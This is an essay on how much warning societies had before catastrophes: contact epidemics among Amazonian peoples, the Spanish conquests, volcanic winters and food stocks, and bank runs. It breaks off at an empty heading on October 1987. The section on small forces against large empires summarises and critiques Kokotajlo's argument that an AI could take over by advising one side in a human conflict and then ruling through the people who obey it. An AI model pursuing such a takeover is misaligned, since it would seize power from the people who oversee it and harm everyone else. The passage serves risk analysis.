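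How often large epidemics leave no time to respond depends on the countermeasure. The pandemics of 1918, 1957, 2009 and 2020 all did much of their damage before an effective vaccine was widely available. If that pattern continues, vaccines will come too late to prevent much of the damage in nearly every pandemic. Quarantine comes too late less often, at least in places that hear about the danger in time and can close their borders.

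## How much time contact with outsiders left indigenous societies

Indigenous societies in the Americas could rarely keep out the people who came to trade, preach or take land. These outsiders brought new diseases, and many stayed. Epidemics, violence and forced labor often followed one another within a few years, so it is hard to say when the shock of contact began. The best measurements come from the Amazon, where some groups had no peaceful contact with outsiders until the 1970s or 1980s, when missionaries and officials could count them.

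### Population counts from Brazil

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses census records for the 238 indigenous societies in Brazil that had survived contact. About 75 percent of the known societies had died out, so there may once have been about 950. The paper dates contact from the start of sustained peaceful relations with missionaries, government workers or other Brazilians. For 24 societies, it has one count at contact and at least one more from the next twenty years. Those populations fell by an average of 43 percent and reached their lowest counts an average of 8.6 years after contact.

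But about nine-tenths of the loss seems to have happened before the official date of contact. For 22 societies the team also had older estimates, from an average of 45 years before contact, and these were on average 5.5 times the population at contact. So out of every 100 people, about 18 were left when peaceful contact began and about 10 at the low point. This comparison is rough because it combines averages from different sets of societies. Populations shrank by about 4 percent a year before the official date of contact and 6 percent a year after it.

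Even in half a century of decline, a village of a few hundred people could not produce the countermeasures that would have worked: vaccines, antibiotics and enforceable land rights. How quickly it could respond depended on how long outsiders took to help.

Most of the surviving groups then grew by about 4 percent a year, among the fastest rates on record for any human population. At that rate, a group recovers from a 43 percent loss in about 14 years and from a 90 percent loss in about 60. Growth was fast partly because epidemics had mostly killed infants and old people, leaving a high share of survivors of childbearing age, but some of it came from groups merging. Groups near roads and towns did not recover noticeably faster than remote ones, which would be surprising if medicine drove the recovery, though Hamilton and colleagues caution that such data may be too coarse to show its effect.

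All these figures describe societies that survived long enough for someone to count them, so the averages leave out those that died out sooner. In the team's simulations, a group of two people had a 98 percent chance of dying out within a century of contact, while a group of more than 500 had almost no chance of dying out. The median group had 245 people at contact, so many were small enough to be in danger. If the three-quarters of societies that disappeared lost everyone and the rest lost nine-tenths, the average society lost 97 or 98 percent of its people. That fits the team's figure of more than 95 percent for Brazil's indigenous population as a whole.

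### How fast epidemics became less deadly

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles accounts of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of them. The median epidemic killed 18 percent of the population within a year, or 32 people in a group of 180. The mean was 25 percent, about the share that Western Samoa lost to influenza in 1918, and the worst epidemic killed 97 percent.

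Epidemics became less deadly as the years passed after contact. The best-fitting curve is

*y* = 0.26 × e^(−0.036*x*),

where *y* is the share of a population that an epidemic kills per year and *x* is the number of years since contact. An epidemic right at contact would kill 26 percent. The share then halves every

ln 2 / 0.036 ≈ 19 years,

which takes it to about 4 percent after 50 years and below 1 percent after a century. Few other records show so directly how fast societies adapted to a shock.

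The death rate took nineteen years to halve, while epidemics came about every seven years, and more often soon after contact. Ignoring births, a group that had epidemics at contact, seven years later and fourteen years later would lose half its people before the death rate had halved.

Death rates in individual societies varied widely around this curve, and time since contact explains only about 19 percent of the variation. The Kayapó of Brazil, the only people with enough records to track separately, had a much higher death rate at first, but it halved in less than six years.

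The curve also combines changes inside these societies with changes outside them. More people had been exposed to the diseases in childhood, but clinics and vaccination campaigns had also spread, and visitors were more likely to be vaccinated. When Walker and colleagues separated the two trends, death rates fell by about 3 percent for each year since contact and by a further 1.6 percent for each calendar year. Together, these declines would halve a society's death rate in about 15 years. Part of the decline may also be an artifact, because the societies that suffered most sometimes died out and had no later epidemics to record.

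### Contact with doctors present

Kim Hill, an anthropologist on that team, was present within weeks of several first contacts. When a band of Northern Aché in Paraguay made contact in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists brought food to the sick and injected antibiotics when respiratory infections turned into pneumonia. One of the band's 25 people died. A missionary family contacted another Aché group, at Puerto Barra, in 1979 and was still caring for it in 2015. None of its 35 people died from the contact. At the median death rate, a single epidemic would have killed about 11 of the 60 people in the two groups.

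The care had to continue to prevent deaths. Missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru for up to six months, but dozens of people died within a few weeks after the missionaries went on leave. Many people also died in an Aché community in 1975, when missionaries who had provided care for a year took a vacation.

These cases are few and small, and one of the people reporting them took part in the work. But they suggest that a prepared team can cut the response time to almost nothing, because it brings the medicine and, unlike the people it meets, chooses when to arrive.

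At least 50 groups in lowland South America still live in isolation, and the governments of Brazil, Colombia and Peru generally leave them alone. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016), in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, doubt that this keeps them safe. They used satellite images to track the forest clearings of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing. The other seven each had fewer than 120 people and showed no sizable growth. They recommend that governments contact the groups that are not growing, if doctors can stay for years, and that they keep watching the others from a distance.

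The Yora's experience shows how much depends on the doctors staying. Supporters of the present policy can reasonably doubt that governments would pay for decades of care where health services are already meager. But isolation may end anyway, since loggers, miners and drug traffickers make many of today's contacts.

Satellite images might warn that a specific group is close to making contact. The Txapanawa, a group of about 40 people, began clearing less land in 2008, six years before they approached outsiders in June 2014. Researchers recognized the sign only in hindsight.

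### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

The Aztec and Inca empires had millions of subjects, large armies and fast messengers, so one might expect them to have responded better than a village could.

| | Mexico | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish ships first reach the empire's coast | 1518 | 1526–1528 |
| First epidemic | 1520 | Mid to late 1520s |
| Invasion begins | April 1519 | 1532 |
| Spaniards seize the emperor | November 1519 | November 1532 |
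| Capital falls | August 1521 | November 1533 |
| Time from first ships to fall of capital | 3 years | 5–7 years |

(Steinhardt's list of catastrophes starts the Mexican smallpox epidemic in 1519, a year earlier than most accounts.)

If the first ships count as a specific warning, the Aztecs had about a year and a half before Hernán Cortés took their emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The Incas had at least four years before Francisco Pizarro did the same to Atahualpa. Either army could have reached the few hundred foreigners from the day they landed. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in the summer of 1520 and inflicted heavy losses. In 1536 the Inca ruler Manco wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital, Cuzco.

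Both empires could fight back, but neither fought seriously until the invaders had a foothold. The reports from the coast were probably no easier to act on than the earthquake report that reached Colombo in 2004, because nobody who received them had seen what such visitors did after landing. Recognizing the danger sooner might only have delayed the conquest, since more Spaniards would have followed.

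The timing was worse for disease. The epidemic in Peru, which many historians think was smallpox, probably spread overland from Spanish settlements farther north. It is thought to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought a civil war over the throne, and Pizarro arrived as that war was ending. The Incas therefore suffered serious harm from contact before they could learn what the Spaniards intended. An effective countermeasure, the smallpox vaccine, did not reach Mexico until 1804, 284 years after the first smallpox epidemic there.

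### Small forces against large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that an AI system would not need overwhelming technology to take over the world. He notes that Cortés landed with about 500 men and Pizarro with 168. Their steel, horses and guns were better than what they faced, but an armored soldier could still be killed and gunpowder ran short. They knew little about the countries they were invading. They also fought other Spaniards, including a force twice the size of Cortés's own that had come to arrest him.

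Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to a modest lead in technology combined with more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. In his third case, Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannon. Kokotajlo suggests that, by analogy, an AI system might start by advising one side in a human conflict and end up ruling through the people who obeyed it.

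Critics replied that disease mostly explained the conquests. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the concession after reading three history books. The dates partly support him. Cortés had already captured Moctezuma and found allies when smallpox broke out, and most of Mexico's population loss came after the capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. But the final siege began after smallpox had swept through the city and killed Moctezuma's successor, and in Peru the epidemic came before the conquest. Neither case can show what would have happened without disease.

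Plague and civil war played no part in Afonso's victories, so his career is good evidence that a small force can seize important points in a much larger system. It doesn't show that such a force can take over the whole system, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

The Spaniards also relied on local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so the Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army. Kokotajlo regards winning those allies as part of the skill he is describing. The outcome favors his reading over one in which the Spaniards joined an uprising by the Aztecs' rivals and subjects, because the Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their allies too. The Tlaxcalans, who had sheltered Cortés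 after his retreat, had more time than the Aztecs to see that danger coming, but by then the only army able to stop him was gone.

He also anticipates the objection that he picked these cases because they succeeded. He argues that three conquerors from the same corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that there is no long list of failures against similar targets because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Based on Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that there would be a third such case, then looked for one and found Afonso.

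That prediction is some evidence, but the three cases, like Miller's list of precedents, leave out the failures. Spain did not conquer the last Maya kingdom until 1697 and never subdued most of the Mapuche in southern Chile. Perhaps the Maya and the Mapuche held out because neither people had a single ruler whose capture could paralyze the rest. If so, the speed of the two famous conquests depended on how centralized the conquered states were, as well as on what a small invading force could do.

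Even these quick conquests took at least a year from the landing to the fall of the capital. If an AI takeover followed the same course, people would have months to act, but they could waste them by misjudging what the AI would do, as Atahualpa misjudged the Spanish.

### Immunity or colonial rule

Indigenous populations across the Americas fell by an estimated 75 to 95 percent. Researchers still disagree about the main cause, and how much warning societies had depends on the answer. If disease caused most of the deaths, a society could lose much of its population before it met any Europeans. If colonial rule did, the worst harm came once settlers were strong enough to seize land and labor, which could take decades.

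*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) describes the two positions. Under the "Virgin Soil" hypothesis, people in the Americas had no history of exposure to diseases such as smallpox and measles and were unusually vulnerable to them. Under the "Black Legend" hypothesis, disease was only one of several causes, along with war, killings, famine, forced relocation and falling birth rates.

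Eyewitness accounts of severe epidemics are the main evidence for the first view, though the writers diagnosed diseases by their symptoms and could have confused them. Supporters of the second view point out that a person with smallpox stops being infectious in less time than a ship took to cross the Atlantic, so the virus could cross only by spreading from person to person on board. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic in the Caribbean began in 1518, 26 years after Columbus arrived. By then Hispaniola had lost most of its people, although other diseases may have come earlier.

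The written sources are also biased in opposite directions. Colonial writers had reason to blame disease for deaths their own side had caused, while defenders of indigenous people may have played down disease to draw attention to atrocities. The size of the loss also depends on estimates of the population before contact, which range from 10 million to 120 million.

Genetic studies avoid the bias of written sources but cannot show what caused the deaths. Lindo, Huerta-Sánchez and colleagues (2016), in *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population*, compared the genes of 25 ancient people from the coast of British Columbia with those of 25 living Tsimshian, their probable descendants. They inferred that the effective population, roughly the number of people passing on genes, fell by 57 percent about 175 years ago. Smallpox epidemics struck the region in the nineteenth century,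 with death rates of up to 70 percent in places. The best estimate places the decline more than sixty years after Europeans first reached that coast in 1774, with a margin of error of about fifty years either way.

Lindo and colleagues also found that every ancient person they could test carried the same variant of an immune gene, but its frequency had dropped to 36 percent among living people. They suspect the variant was suited to local diseases and became a handicap when new ones arrived. Collen and colleagues are more cautious, because chance can also change gene frequencies sharply in a small population.

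The Amazonian record suggests that both sides of the dispute are partly right. The Aché had no more immunity to outside diseases than other isolated groups, yet nearly all of those who had antibiotics, food and steady nursing survived. Europeans had lived with smallpox for many centuries, and it still killed about 30 percent of those who caught it. The important difference may have been that most European adults had survived it as children. In a population without that protection, people of all ages fell ill together, and few were well enough to fetch food or look after children. War, hunger or forced labor would make such an epidemic far deadlier. On this view, the germs could arrive without warning, but the death toll depended partly on what the colonists did.

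### Where the collapse came generations later

In the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, people had known about Europeans for about eighty years before the native population collapsed. The archaeologist Matthew Liebmann and his colleagues mapped 18 abandoned villages with airborne lasers and estimated the population from the size of the buildings. They dated the villages' end by counting the rings of trees that had sprouted in the ruins. *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States* (2016) puts the decline at 87 percent. According to Harvard Gazette's *New World devastation* (2016), Europeans first reached the region in 1539, but disease took hold only after 1620, around the time missionaries were founding churches there. By 1680 the population had fallen from about 6,500 to fewer than 900.

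That means the population halved about every 21 years on average. It may have fallen in a few sudden epidemics or more steadily, and tree rings cannot show which.

An empty village also doesn't prove that everyone in it died. *Multiscale perspectives of fire, climate and humans in western North America* attributes the abandonment of Jemez villages partly to disease and conflict, and partly to people moving, sometimes by force, to missions at lower elevations. Crowding at the missions may have made epidemics worse, which would explain why the collapse came after the missions and not after the first explorers.

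Liebmann argues that if a region with such early contact had not collapsed by 1610, it is hard to believe that anywhere else north of Mexico had. That is a lot to infer from one province, because a dry, thinly settled plateau could have escaped epidemics that spread easily along the Mississippi, where a Spanish army had marched in the early 1540s. The Jemez villages do show that mass death did not always follow quickly after first contact.

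Some populations were shrinking before Europeans arrived. Robinson, Bocinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Dendrochronological dates confirm a Late Prehistoric population decline in the American Southwest*, report radiocarbon evidence of widespread collapses in and beyond the region between 1300 and 1600. A genetic study, *Demographic History of Indigenous Populations in Mesoamerica Based on mtDNA Sequence Data*, finds that decline in Mexico and its neighbors began a few hundred years before contact. Neither method dates events precisely, but anyone who compares a medieval peak with a colonial low point will attribute some earlier losses to contact.

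The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico, including the Jemez, had early warning of Spanish violence, since an expedition fought several of their towns in the winter of 1540–41. They learned little from it about epidemics or life under the missions. In 1680 they revolted together and drove the Spaniards out of New Mexico for twelve years, but by then the Jemez had already lost most of their people.

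## How much warning volcanic winters gave

A volcanic winter is a spell of unusually cold years after a large eruption. An eruption around 1345 probably helped bring plague to Italy by ruining harvests, but most of the harm from volcanic winters came from hunger. Societies couldn't keep out a haze in the upper atmosphere as they sometimes could an infected ship or an army, so they could only store food, import it or grow different crops.

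### From an eruption to a failed harvest

Sulfur cools the climate much more than ash does. Ash falls out of the air within days or weeks, but a powerful eruption can also push sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds. Over the following weeks the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, which winds spread into a thin haze around one hemisphere or the whole planet. The haze reflects some sunlight back into space, cooling the land below. The cooling usually lasts one to three years because there is no rain in the stratosphere to wash the droplets out. Crops fail if frost kills the seedlings or if a cold, wet summer keeps the grain from ripening.

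In *Volcanoes, Climate, and Society*, Büntgen, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2026) matched sulfur in polar ice with summer temperatures inferred from tree rings. They found 38 eruptions between AD 1 and 1900 that each put at least 6 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere, about as much as Pinatubo in the Philippines did in 1991. Summers in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics cooled by an average of 0.72°C after these eruptions. The cooling was sharpest at the start, and temperatures took more than two decades to recover fully, though trees' slow regrowth may exaggerate the recovery time. After 14 of the eruptions, any cooling was indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

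An average global temperature change of less than a degree can hide a disaster, because the same eruption may turn one region cold and wet and another warm and dry. Boyd and Cassidy (2026) point out in *Volcanoes, climate shocks, and the next global systemic-risk trigger* that people's food depends on regional conditions rather than the global mean.

### Near the volcano and far away

People who live near a volcano often get some warning. Rising magma cracks the rock and sets off earthquakes, usually for several months before an eruption but sometimes for only a few days, the volcanologist Mike Cassidy told Nautilus in 2022. Officials moved 25,000 people away from Merapi in Indonesia several days before it erupted in 2010, and 20,000 people in the Caribbean left one day before an eruption in 2021. Such warnings depend on instruments, and only 27 percent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer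 nearby, according to the University of Cambridge.

The same signs are of little use to a farmer on another continent, because volcanologists still can't forecast the size of an eruption well. Even a huge explosion may not cool the climate. When an undersea volcano in Tonga erupted in January 2022, seawater removed much of its sulfur. For distant societies, warning time therefore runs from when the sulfur reaches the stratosphere to when people begin to go hungry.

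| Eruption | Earliest possible sign far away | First harvest at risk | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown volcano, 536 | Dim sun, spring 536 | Late summer 536 | 4–6 months |
| Samalas, 1257 | Eruption, between May and October 1257 | Late summer 1258 | 10–16 months |
| Tambora, 1815 | Eruption, April 1815 | Late summer 1816 | About 16 months |

Hardly anyone could use this time, because nobody knew what the sign meant. In the 1780s Benjamin Franklin suggested that a summer "dry fog" might mean a hard winter was coming, but he was unsure where the fog came from. The meteorologist William Humphreys linked eruptions to farm output in 1913, almost a century after Tambora.

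### 536 and the decade after

In the spring of 536, people around the Mediterranean saw the sun grow dim. The historian Procopius wrote that it shone without brightness, like the moon, for the whole year. The volcano that caused this was somewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, perhaps in Iceland, which nobody had yet settled, so no account from anyone living nearby survives, according to a Nautilus article.

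The summer cooling that began in 536 was the strongest that Büntgen and colleagues found. It averaged 1.49°C in the first year, 1.31°C over the first two years and 1.12°C over the first three, so successive summers were about 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7°C colder than normal. Another eruption, around 540, put 32 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere before the climate had recovered. The cold phase lasted until about 660.

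Irish annals record a failure of bread. In Italy Cassiodorus, the kingdom's senior civil official, told his deputy to make up for the poor harvest with the previous year's surplus, and he had state granaries in the north sell millet cheaply to the hungry. That was probably the best any government could do within one season, and it worked only if the previous harvest had been good. The war in Italy also contributed to the hunger there. Nobody has a reliable count of the famine deaths, and the arrival of the Plague of Justinian in 541 makes it even harder to tell how many people the cold killed.

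### Samalas, 1257

In 1257, the volcano Samalas, on the Indonesian island of Lombok, released about 59 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere, the most of any eruption between AD 1 and 1900. England suffered a famine the following year. The chronicler Matthew Paris wrote that 15,000 poor people died in London, which would have been a large part of the city's population. Richard of Cornwall, the English king's brother, sent about fifty shiploads of grain from Germany, and the crown forbade Londoners to buy it to hoard.

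England's harvest failed in 1257, too early for the eruption's haze to have caused it, although the 2022 Nautilus article links a mass grave in London to the eruption. Sébastien Guillet and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the eruption worsened existing food crises in England and Japan but did not start them. If so, the English had more warning of trouble than the table implies, but they had also eaten much of their reserve before the volcanic cold arrived.

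Samalas also caused less cooling than expected from the amount of sulfur it released. The Northern Hemisphere stayed cool for several years, but Samalas is not among the half-dozen eruptions that Büntgen and colleagues single out for severe summer cooling.

### Tambora and the summer of 1816

Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, had rumbled since 1812. Its first large explosion, on 5 April 1815, gave people nearby a further warning five days before the main eruption. The University of Cambridge puts the region's death toll at about 100,000, with many dying from hunger after ash buried their fields.

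In Europe and North America, the eruption had little noticeable effect for a year. Then snow fell in New England in June 1816, and it rained through most of the summer in central Europe. Grain prices kept rising until about June 1817, so the onset time, from the first bad weather to peak prices, was close to a year. Hunger and typhus killed tens of thousands of people in Ireland alone, but there is no agreed worldwide death toll.

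Governments responded after the harvest failed. Britain opened its ports to foreign grain in November 1816, and France bought grain abroad and subsidized bread in Paris. Prussia set aside two million thalers that November to buy Baltic grain for its hungry Rhine provinces, but much of the grain arrived only in the spring or summer of 1817. If anyone had understood in 1815 that Tambora's eruption would damage harvests, Prussia could have placed the order a year earlier, when grain was cheaper and the Baltic ports were open.

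It is uncertain how much the world cooled after Tambora. The University of Cambridge gives a global drop of one degree. Mattin, Barker and colleagues (2026) cite 0.4 to 0.8°C for up to two years in *Physical and glaciochemical signals of the ~25.3 ka Ōruanui supereruption*. Büntgen and colleagues find no substantial summer cooling when they average over the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics. These claims may conflict less than they seem to, because the cold was worst in the parts of Europe and North America where people wrote most about it. An unidentified volcano had also erupted in 1809, so some of the cooling may have come before Tambora. Eos reports that climate models and natural records still disagree about how the climate responds to eruptions.

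### Did eruptions bring down states?

Writers have blamed eruptions for the fall of dynasties and empires on several continents, and the timing is sometimes suggestive. Boyd and Cassidy describe research on Okmok, a remote Alaskan volcano that erupted in 43 BC, about when cold and famine struck the late Roman Republic, Egypt and China.

But large eruptions are common enough that many collapses would follow one by chance. The eruptions on Büntgen and colleagues' list came about 50 years apart on average, so roughly 18 percent of years fall within a decade after one. Even if eruptions had no effect on politics, nearly one collapse in five would follow an eruption within ten years. It is also easy to read too much into quiet periods. Büntgen and colleagues note that the longest gap on the list, from 304 to 433, coincides with the zenith of the Roman Empire, but most historians would put the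 zenith in the second century, and the Goths sacked Rome during the gap, in 410.

Comparing neighboring countries that endured the same cold is more informative than matching the dates of eruptions and crises. In the 1690s harvests failed and very many people died in Scotland, Finland and Norway, but grain imports seem to have spared Norway some of the harm. IAVCEI's *Societal Responses and Impacts from Volcano-Induced Climate Shocks* (2025) also notes that some societies survived conditions under which others declined, for example through trade. Boyd and Cassidy conclude that eruptions mostly amplify existing trouble. They also distinguish a single eruption, which brings a shock of two to four years, from a cluster, which can depress a society for seven to fifteen years because the next eruption comes before the society has refilled its granaries. That makes the cluster of the 530s and 540s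 a better candidate for a volcanic crisis than the eruption of 1257.

### Toba

A much larger claim concerns Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Volcanologists measure an eruption's size by the mass it throws out:

magnitude = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7.

Each step up the magnitude scale means ten times as much erupted material. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) lists Toba, the largest eruption of the last 100,000 years, at magnitude 9.1. That is more than a hundred times the mass of a magnitude-7 eruption.

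In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose argued that the Toba eruption caused a volcanic winter of several years and reduced humanity to perhaps a few thousand people. This would explain why humans are genetically so alike, as if we all descended from a small population.

Archaeologists have since dug through the Toba layer in several places without finding evidence of a catastrophe. In southern India, Michael Petraglia's team found similar stone tools above and below the ash, though critics replied that the tools can't be used to identify which kind of humans made them. People kept living at Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, while microscopic glass from Toba fell there. Mud from Lake Malawi shows no strong cooling after the eruption. John Kappelman's team reported in 2024 that people at a site in Ethiopia got through a drier period by eating more fish.

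The genetic evidence has also shifted away from a worldwide population crash. Reconstructions from whole genomes show a long decline that was much deeper outside Africa than within it. Small groups leaving Africa would produce that pattern, whereas a worldwide crash should have hit Africans as hard. These methods blur events over thousands of years, so they cannot exclude a brief disaster with a quick recovery, but the results can be explained without one.

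Research on a more recent supereruption, New Zealand's Ōruanui eruption about 25,300 years ago, suggests a similar conclusion. Mattin and colleagues estimate that it put some 114 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere, nearly four times as much as Tambora. In their simulations, the world cools by up to 3°C and the haze lasts four to five years, but the effects on climate probably don't last for decades. Toba was several times larger, so its winter may have been worse.

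Humanity's survival of the Toba eruption is only weak reassurance for people who live on grain. A forager who loses one food can start looking for another the same day, but a farming society that loses its crop has to wait for the next harvest.

### How often

The rate that people now quote most often comes from Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism during the last glacial*. They looked for eruptions that left sulfur in both Greenland and Antarctica between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. After leaving out a stretch where they could not match the two sets of ice cores, they had about 43,000 years of record and 69 eruptions with a stronger effect on climate than Tambora. That is 1.6 per thousand years, or one every 625 years. If eruptions come at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a century is

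1 − e^(−100/625) = 0.148, or about 15 percent.

Cassidy and his colleague Lara Mani gave the figure as "one-in-six" in 2022. They probably divided 100 by 625, which gives 16 percent and is close enough for most purposes.

Rougier and colleagues instead used the geological record, which has many gaps because erosion and later deposits hide old eruptions. For most eruption sizes, they counted only eruptions from the recent centuries or millennia for which they judged the record complete, and they allowed for some missing large eruptions.

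| Evidence | Kind of eruption | Average gap in years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cores (Lin and colleagues) | Stronger climate effect than Tambora | 625 | 15% |
| Rocks (Rougier and colleagues) | Magnitude 7 or more | 1,200 (680–2,100) | 8% (5–14%) |
| Ice cores (Lin and colleagues) | Climate effect at least equal to Ōruanui | About 14,000 | 0.7% |
| Rocks (Rougier and colleagues) | Magnitude 8 or more | 17,000 (5,200–48,000) | 0.6% (0.2–1.9%) |

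The two methods nearly agree about the largest eruptions but differ by a factor of two for the next size down, partly because they count different things. Ice-core counts can include a sulfur-rich eruption below magnitude 7, which geological counts would leave out. So "a magnitude-7 eruption every 625 years" only loosely describes what Lin and colleagues found, although their measure is better for judging the risk to harvests. Other ice-core counts give both higher and lower rates. The last 2,500 years had five eruptions about as strong as Tambora or stronger, one every 500 years, while a longer Antarctic record suggests about one per millennium. All these estimates fall within a range of 8 to 18 percent chance per century.

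Research from 2026 hasn't settled the matter, but it gives a clearer picture of smaller eruptions. Boyd and Cassidy report that the climate scientist Anja Schmidt puts the chance of Pinatubo-scale cooling before 2100 at 70 percent. That fits Büntgen and colleagues' list, whose rate of one eruption every 50 years implies a 77 percent chance over the 74 years to 2100. Counting only the 24 eruptions that clearly cooled the summer implies about 61 percent. Schmidt also wants an index that ranks eruptions by their effect on climate, because the usual explosivity scale does not track sulfur reliably. Volcanoes at high northern latitudes would rank higher on such an index. The five such eruptions on the list that clearly cooled the summer did so by 1.1°C on average, compared with 0.7°C for the tropical ones.

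None of these rates helps anyone predict the next eruption. *Future volcanic eruptions shift the timing of net-zero emissions* (Rehfeld, 2026) calls large eruptions "inevitable, unpredictable", meaning that people can know more will happen but not when.

### How long the food would last

Satellites would now detect a large sulfur cloud within days, so distant governments could use the months of warning that people in 1815 did not use. Whether those months would be enough depends on food supplies. In recent years, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated that the cereal stocks left at the end of each season equal about 30 percent of a year's use, or less than four months' supply. Since a cold summer rarely destroys a whole harvest, the stocks would usually last longer than that. If the harvest falls short by a fraction *f* and consumption stays the same, the stocks last 0.30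 / *f* years.

| Shortfall in the world harvest | Time until stocks run out |
|---|---|
| 9% | 40 months |
| 25% | 14 months |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 90% | 4 months |

The top row uses the fall in maize production that Boyd and Cassidy attribute to Pinatubo, although an El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, may have caused some of it. With a fall that size, the world could eat from its stores for more than three years, longer than most volcanic winters last. Governments could stretch the stores further by slaughtering livestock early, since animals eat about a third of the world's cereals.

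This arithmetic holds only if countries share their grain. China holds roughly half of the stored grain, and exporters tend to stop selling abroad when prices rise. In 2007 and 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within months after several governments restricted exports, though the world's harvest was good. Boyd and Cassidy list export bans and panic buying among the responses that made past volcanic crises worse. A poor country that imports its food could therefore run out within weeks while the world still had plenty.

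For a deeper shortfall, people would need food that grows in weak sunlight. Florian Ulrich Jehn and his colleagues calculated in 2024 that tropical seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45 percent of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, even after a nuclear war had darkened the sky. A northern eruption in spring, like that of 536, might leave four to six months before the first bad harvest, and stocks would cover a 50 percent shortfall for another seven. Those 11 to 13 months would be barely enough to build the farms if governments started at once, and too few if they waited to see the harvest. After a tropical eruption timed like Tambora's, they would have nearly two years.

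Nobody has built seaweed farms on anything close to that scale, so the estimate could easily be too optimistic. Jehn's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* asks governments to fund pilot projects now and to agree on emergency trade rules before they need them. The trade rules would be cheaper to prepare but harder to keep, because governments that signed them would have to keep exporting grain while prices rose at home.

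## How much warning financial crashes gave

Of all the shocks that strike whole societies, financial crashes show most clearly how a slow build-up can end in a sudden onset. Debt and prices often rise together for years before a crash, and then lenders lose confidence within days or hours. In a panic, each lender gains by getting out first, though nearly all of them would do better if everyone stayed. Governments face a similar conflict in a bad harvest year, when banning grain exports protects their own people but makes the shortage worse elsewhere.

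### How a bank run works

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. Suppose 100 depositors each have $1 million, uninsured, in a bank and can withdraw it at any time. The bank holds $20 million in cash and has made loans that will bring in $90 million over the next five years. It is sound, because it owns $110 million and owes $100 million. But if it had to sell the loans today, it would get only half of what they will eventually pay, because buyers would have no time to check them.

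The first 20 depositors to leave use up the bank's cash. After that, the bank gives up $2 million of loans for every $1 million it pays out.

| Depositors who leave | Loans sold | Loans left | Owed to those who stay | Each one who stays gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | $90 million | $80 million | $1 million |
| 30 | $20 million | $70 million | $70 million | $1 million |
| 50 | $60 million | $30 million | $50 million | $600,000 |
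| 65 | $90 million | None | $35 million | Nothing |

If no more than 30 depositors withdraw, everyone gets their money back. A depositor who expects more than 30 to withdraw should withdraw too, even if the bank's loans are good. A false rumor can therefore ruin a sound bank if enough depositors think others will believe it.

A central bank can stop the run by lending against the loans at close to their full value. With $80 million from the central bank and its own $20 million in cash, the bank could pay all 100 depositors and repay the central bank later. Once depositors know this, they have little reason to run. But if the loans will bring in only $70 million, the bank owes $10 million more than it owns, and someone has to put in new capital or take the loss. Laeven and Valencia (2026) note in *Systemic Banking Crises Database* that governments find it hard to tell these two problems apart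 during a crisis.

The incentive to leave first also makes the date of a run nearly impossible to forecast, because a credible forecast can itself start a run. If depositors believed a run would start on Friday, they would withdraw their money on Thursday, and anyone who foresaw that would withdraw on Wednesday. Forecasting a volcanic eruption, by contrast, doesn't affect when it happens.

### 1929 to 1933

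The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 13 percent on 28 October 1929 and another 12 percent the next day. Most of the economic damage came later. Bank runs began in the autumn of 1930 and returned in 1931 and 1933, and about 9,000 American banks failed. Output per person fell by 29 percent from 1929 to 1933, according to NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*. Many other countries had severe slumps at the same time.

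Congress founded the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 1913 largely to prevent banking panics. The Fed had about a year between the stock-market crash of 1929 and the first wave of bank runs, but the runs did not end until President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country on 6 March 1933. Sound banks began to reopen a week later, and depositors brought much of their money back. Congress created federal deposit insurance that June.

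These measures took days or months once the government had decided on them, while the economy took three and a half years to reach its low, so in principle there was time to respond. Economists still disagree about how much the gold standard, which tied the dollar to a fixed amount of gold, kept the Federal Reserve from lending more. If it was a real constraint, the response time also includes the time needed to abandon gold, which Britain did in September 1931 and the United States in 1933.

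### October 1987

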